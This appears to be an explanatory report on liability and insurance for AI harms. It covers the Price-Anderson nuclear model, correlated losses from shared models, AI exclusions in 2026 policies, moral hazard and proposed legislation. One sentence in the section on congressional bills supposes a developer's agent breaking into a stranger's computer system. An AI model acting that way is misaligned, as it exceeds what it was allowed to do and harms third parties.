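| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything beyond that | Congress decides | No set sum |

Owners pay nothing into the shared pool until an accident uses up the private insurance. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. The industry is liable for at most about $16.3 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress has to decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act does not specify a source for the money.

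The private layer is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the $500 million it covers. A single pool of insurers sells all of this cover. Every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, so the insurers in the pool know the most they can lose in an accident.

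The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, repaid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has required money from the shared pool. The regulator did not classify Three Mile Island as an extraordinary occurrence, so owners kept their legal defenses.

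The Act has therefore worked well for a small accident, but no large accident has tested it. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Act would limit liability for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site to $47.8 billion.

The shared pool gives an owner little financial reason to keep a bad accident from getting worse. A company with one reactor pays about 1% of the damage the pool covers, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. But every owner pays for everyone's accidents, so they all have a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes an inspection body that the industry runs. After one power company ignored warnings, the body took them to the company's board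 and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

### Does the limit subsidize nuclear power?

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because without it reactor owners would have to insure against larger accidents or bear the risk themselves. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, rejects the reply that the limit has cost nothing because no accident has reached it. If the government paid for a driver's car insurance, the driver would benefit without ever having a crash.

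Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. One academic study put it at up to $33 million per reactor a year. Heyes helped correct an error in that study, which cut the figure about tenfold, and then called both results unreliable. Both inferred insurers' beliefs about larger accidents from the premiums for smaller ones, but Heyes doubted that insurers knew any more than anyone else. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineers' estimates of accident risks and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

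Supporters of the limit argue that there would have been no industry without it. The history partly supports them. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress began replacing that promise with the shared pool in 1975, once there were enough reactors to fund one. But Congress had expected the original law to last ten years, and has now extended it to 2065. Vice President Dick Cheney warned that without renewal "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Heyes answered that this may be true of any subsidized activity, and that supporters still have to show why the activity is worth having and why investors can't see that it is.

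If the Congressional Budget Office is right, full insurance would add so little to the price of electricity that it would hardly stop anyone from building a reactor. The industry's insistence on a limit on its liability makes more sense if nobody would sell that insurance. The accident in the Budget Office's calculation would cause $500 billion of damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital available, and that any one company can buy at most $20 billion of cover. A limit is easier to defend when full insurance is unavailable than when it is merely expensive, and it should rise as insurers become able to cover more.

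### Why a shared model troubles insurers

An insurer uses the premiums of many customers to pay for the losses of a few. If 100 firms each buy $10 million of cover and each have a 1% chance of losing that amount in a year, the insurer expects one loss a year, or $10 million in claims. If the losses are independent, five or more will occur in only about 0.3% of years, so $40 million is enough to pay every claim in the other 99.7%.

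Now suppose all 100 firms use one AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the remaining year they total $1 billion.

The difference affects the premium because investors want a return on the money that an insurer keeps ready for claims. The table is based on an assumed return of 8% a year more than the money would earn in safe investments.

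| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer keeps ready | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly return on that money | $3.2 million | $80 million |
| Premium per firm, before other costs | $132,000 | $900,000 |

A firm that uses the shared model would pay $900,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $100,000, so few firms would buy this insurance voluntarily.

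Selling more policies normally helps. The standard deviation measures how far claims typically stray from their average. For n independent customers who each have a probability p of the same loss, the standard deviation divided by expected claims is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

With p at 1%, this is about 1 for 100 customers and 0.1 for 10,000, so a large insurer can predict its claims fairly well. If all the customers fail together, the result is about 10 however many policies the insurer sells.

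Even a small shared risk can bankrupt an insurer that seems sound. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but the worst year in 200. Suppose nine-tenths of each firm's 1% annual risk is its own and one-tenth comes from the shared model. The shared failure would then happen once in a thousand years on average, which is too rare for the rules to require capital for it, so the insurer could meet them with $40 million. When the failure happened, customers would receive about four cents for each dollar they lost.

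Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also hit many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI model failures are harder to insure. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses and its strength can be measured, whereas a model can fail because of a routine update, and there is no equivalent of wind speed for measuring the failure's severity. An insurer can also limit how many houses it covers on one coast, but it may not know which of its customers rely on the same model.

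*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives the example of a model with a 1% chance each year of failing and costing each of 10 million customers $50,000. This risk adds $5 billion a year to expected claims. In the year of the failure, claims would come to $500 billion, nearly half the capital in Trout's estimate. The paper recommends private insurance for ordinary errors and a separate public or pooled layer for failures that affect many customers at once, which is roughly how Price-Anderson works.

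Shared AI failures have not yet caused insurers much trouble. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges the risk of simultaneous losses to be low, or manageable through exclusions, because most companies still use AI for narrow tasks. It expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model developers.

### AI exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Most American businesses hold general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to add optional standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote the clauses. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has filed a broader exclusion that extends to other kinds of AI and applies to professional and directors' liability policies.

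Insurers have begun to use these clauses, but it is unclear how widely. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described growing interest. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. Insurers licensed under the ordinary state rules offered nothing to replace the lost cover. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*), still a small share of the American market. In October, brokers were urging clients to check their policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*).

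Congress made reactor owners buy separate cover for the nuclear accidents that ordinary policies exclude. No such law replaces the cover that AI exclusions remove, so a victim may find that a small company has neither insurance nor the money to pay. The wording of AI exclusions may also be hard to apply. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. If an employee copies a wrong figure from a chatbot into a contract, an insurer and its customer can easily disagree about whether the loss arose from AI. Policies that don't mention AI can also lead to disputes (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

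A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues list policies of up to $25 million from Armilla and up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which ties its cover to an audit of the customer's AI system. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has backed developers' guarantees about how well their models perform. Leung and colleagues checked 55 kinds of AI risk against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 53% of the combinations were covered, 20% were excluded and the rest were unclear. These figures come mainly from marketing material, so insurers would probably pay for a smaller share. No product in the study covered an insurer against one model failing for many of the insurer's customers.

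The new policies also do not closely match the harm that has occurred so far. None of the 3,054 reported AI incidents in a companion study involved a model becoming less accurate as conditions changed, though seven products covered that risk. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent problem, but only three products covered it.

Policies also usually limit what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, which matters a great deal for repeated wrongs. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim that exposes the data of 100,000 customers, who then file 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50. Illinois courts argued for years about whether a thousand fingerprint scans were one violation or a thousand. Insurers avoid that dispute by specifying in the contract how to count repeated wrongs.

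AI developers mostly rely on ordinary business insurance policies. Trout reports that, as of 2025, brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI harms seen up to then, such as false statements by chatbots. The policies are less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was far lower. Even $300 million would be a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over its pirated books. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

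### When compulsory insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, leaving customers to pay part of each loss, or refusing coverage.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm on balance only if companies are already taking too little care, for a reason that an insurer can correct, and the insurer does enough to offset moral hazard. Trout finds many such reasons among AI developers. They race one another for customers, they do too little safety research because competitors would benefit from it for free, and many of their founders are overconfident.

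Inability to pay is also a reason, but mainly for smaller developers. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt most of the start-ups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money. Anthropic has since grown enormously, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion.

Trout recommends requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own together. An insurer without competitors would not have to cut prices or overlook bad practices to win customers, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since that would bring in no outside money or scrutiny. Trout works for AIUC and so has an interest in this recommendation.

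Trout sees much less to gain from compulsory insurance for small, frequent losses, partly because customers leave a company whose product keeps failing them. That is reasonable when customers notice the failure, but many people will never notice a $20 error on a bill, so the company will not lose their business over it.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the history of cyber insurance. Many people hoped cyber insurers would push companies toward better security, but the insurers had little reliable data on which precautions worked, and attackers kept changing their methods. Companies also had legal reasons to keep the causes of breaches confidential, which made it harder for insurers to learn from them. Trout acknowledges similar failures elsewhere, including insurers that underpriced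 policies to gain customers and encouraged box-checking.

Cyber insurance has had some success. After ransomware claims surged around 2020, many insurers stopped covering companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could demand this precaution because it was cheap, easy to check and clearly useful. Few precautions against catastrophic AI accidents have all three qualities yet.

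Ordinary AI errors may be easier for insurers to assess. An insurer can test a model on a thousand practice cases, which it can't do with a human lawyer, and every customer will get that same model until the next update. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes insurance for AI legal advice on this basis. The insurer would keep measuring the system's performance against set standards, and the provider's premium would rise or fall with the results.

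### A nuclear-style law for AI developers

In the earlier paper, Trout proposed liability modeled on Price-Anderson for AI accidents that cause a catastrophe or could easily have caused one. Developers of the most powerful models would have to carry insurance and pay, up to a limit, without proof of fault, and nobody else would be liable.

The regime makes developers pay regardless of fault because they are best placed to prevent the accident. Making nobody else liable reduces litigation and keeps an insurer from paying for one accident under several customers' policies. The limit on liability keeps premiums affordable, and Trout argues that it weakens deterrence only slightly as long as it is well above what the developer could have paid anyway. Trout thinks that raising the limit above roughly $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care. Compulsory insurance also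 counters overconfidence. The company that most underestimates a risk will tend to move fastest and win the market, but a premium makes it pay for the risk from the start.

The shared pool would be hard to copy for AI. Price-Anderson spreads a loss over 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies develop the most powerful models. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion, and an accident big enough to require that money might also scare off the investors developers would raise it from.

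The comparison has other weak points. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Engineers can at least estimate how often a reactor of a given design will fail. If only the developer is liable, companies that use its models have less reason to be careful with them. This matters more for AI than for reactors because millions of businesses decide what the models do. Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover private AI risks, since the case for public support is weaker where the technology does not clearly provide a public good.

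Governments may not need to act first. Leung and colleagues expect companies to begin by using more than one model developer and negotiating promises of compensation from developers. Companies in one industry might then insure each other, and a government guarantee would come last. Contracts and second suppliers are already available. A second supplier addresses the cause of the problem by making losses less likely to happen together, but it helps little if both suppliers' models share a weakness.

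### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Some risks are too large for insurance or lawsuits to cover. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, the developer could pay only a small part of it, and if the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a developer took such a risk, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

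Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. It also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a related accident that does $100 million of damage. To make the developer take the $1 billion into account beforehand, a court should add $10 billion to the $100 million in compensation after the smaller accident, because it will be able to impose the extra damages only one time in ten. This is the formula H/p from deterrence theory, where H is the expected harm from the catastrophe and p is the chance that the court can impose the extra damages.

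The proposal deters only if the smaller accident is likely to come first and the same precautions would prevent both. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and lowering the estimate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would cut the award from $10 billion to $1 billion. Even $1 billion is ten times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards at or above that ratio would be constitutional. Many states also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so a start-up that couldn't pay the $10 billion might not be allowed to buy insurance for it.

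A government could charge for the risk in advance instead. Trout suggests that it act as insurer of last resort and collect premiums that reflect each developer's risk, which would amount to a tax on dangerous development. Officials would have to guess at the risk, as Weil's jury would, but they could revise their estimate every year, and the developer would pay even if no smaller accident ever happened.

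### Who is liable in the bills before Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a draft circulating in Congress in late 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a developer's agent broke into a stranger's computer system, the liability clause would give the stranger a clear defendant. The clause might do less for people who use the model, because a court could decide that a customer is not a third party. It may also not cover harm from a model that does exactly what a careless company told it to do.

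A California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit simply by saying that the system acted on its own (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the law doesn't settle how the developer and the user should divide the damages.

The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers instead. If a doctor or lawyer relied on an AI product and harmed a client, the client generally could not sue the developer, as long as the developer had published information about the model's design and limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

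The Lummis bill relies on professionals to catch errors, and most of these professionals already carry insurance. But if 50,000 doctors use one faulty model, their insurers receive many claims at once, and none of those insurers can repair the model. Insurers could charge doctors more for using unreliable products, which would put some indirect pressure on developers. Leaving the developer liable puts that pressure directly on the only company that can repair the model.

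### The standard example with a $200 million policy

Suppose the firm in the standard example has a 1% chance each year of making the error that costs its customers $200 million. A policy covering the full amount would cost $2 million a year before loading, the extra that insurers charge for expenses, profit and the money they keep ready. If the insurer had to keep $200 million ready for this firm alone, charging for an 8% return on that money would raise the premium to $18 million a year.

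The risk is so small that the $60 million fix would take 30 years to pay for itself. A cheaper precaution shows the effect of insurance better. Suppose a yearly test costs $500,000 and halves the risk, which prevents an average of $1 million of harm a year. The table compares the firm, assuming it must compensate every victim, with a start-up that could do the same harm but has only $20 million.

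| Firm's net worth | Insurance | What the test saves the firm each year | Does it pay for the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | None | $1 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion | Full cover at a premium that follows the risk | $1 million | Yes |
| $20 million | None | $100,000 | No |
| $20 million | Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
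| $20 million | Full cover at a premium that follows the risk | $1 million | Yes |

Compulsory insurance improves the start-up's decision if the premium is lower for firms that buy the test. It can't improve the larger firm's decision, which was right without insurance, and it makes that decision worse if the premium is fixed. The discount doesn't have to match the full $1 million reduction in expected harm, because the test is worth buying as long as the discount is more than half of that. With a fixed premium, the insurer could get the same result by setting a deductible of more than $100 million, but the start-up doesn't have $100 million.

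In the original example, the error is certain to happen unless the firm buys the $60 million fix. An insurer that didn't know this might still charge $2 million, and the firm would save $60 million by skipping the fix and leaving the insurer to pay $200 million. Insurers normally refuse to pay for losses that a customer knew were coming. This encourages the firm to buy the fix if it has already found the error, but it also gives the firm a reason not to look for the error. To make the fix worth buying, the insurer would have to make the firm pay at least 30% of the loss, or raise its premium afterward by $12 million a year for five years.

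Damages of $1,000 per violation would be much harder to insure. At a 1% yearly risk, insuring the full $10 billion would cost $100 million a year before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. The largest of the new AI policies pays at most $50 million. Many policies also exclude penalties and damages that exceed the victim's loss. If a law required the firm to insure the whole $10 billion, the firm would probably have to close, however careful it was.
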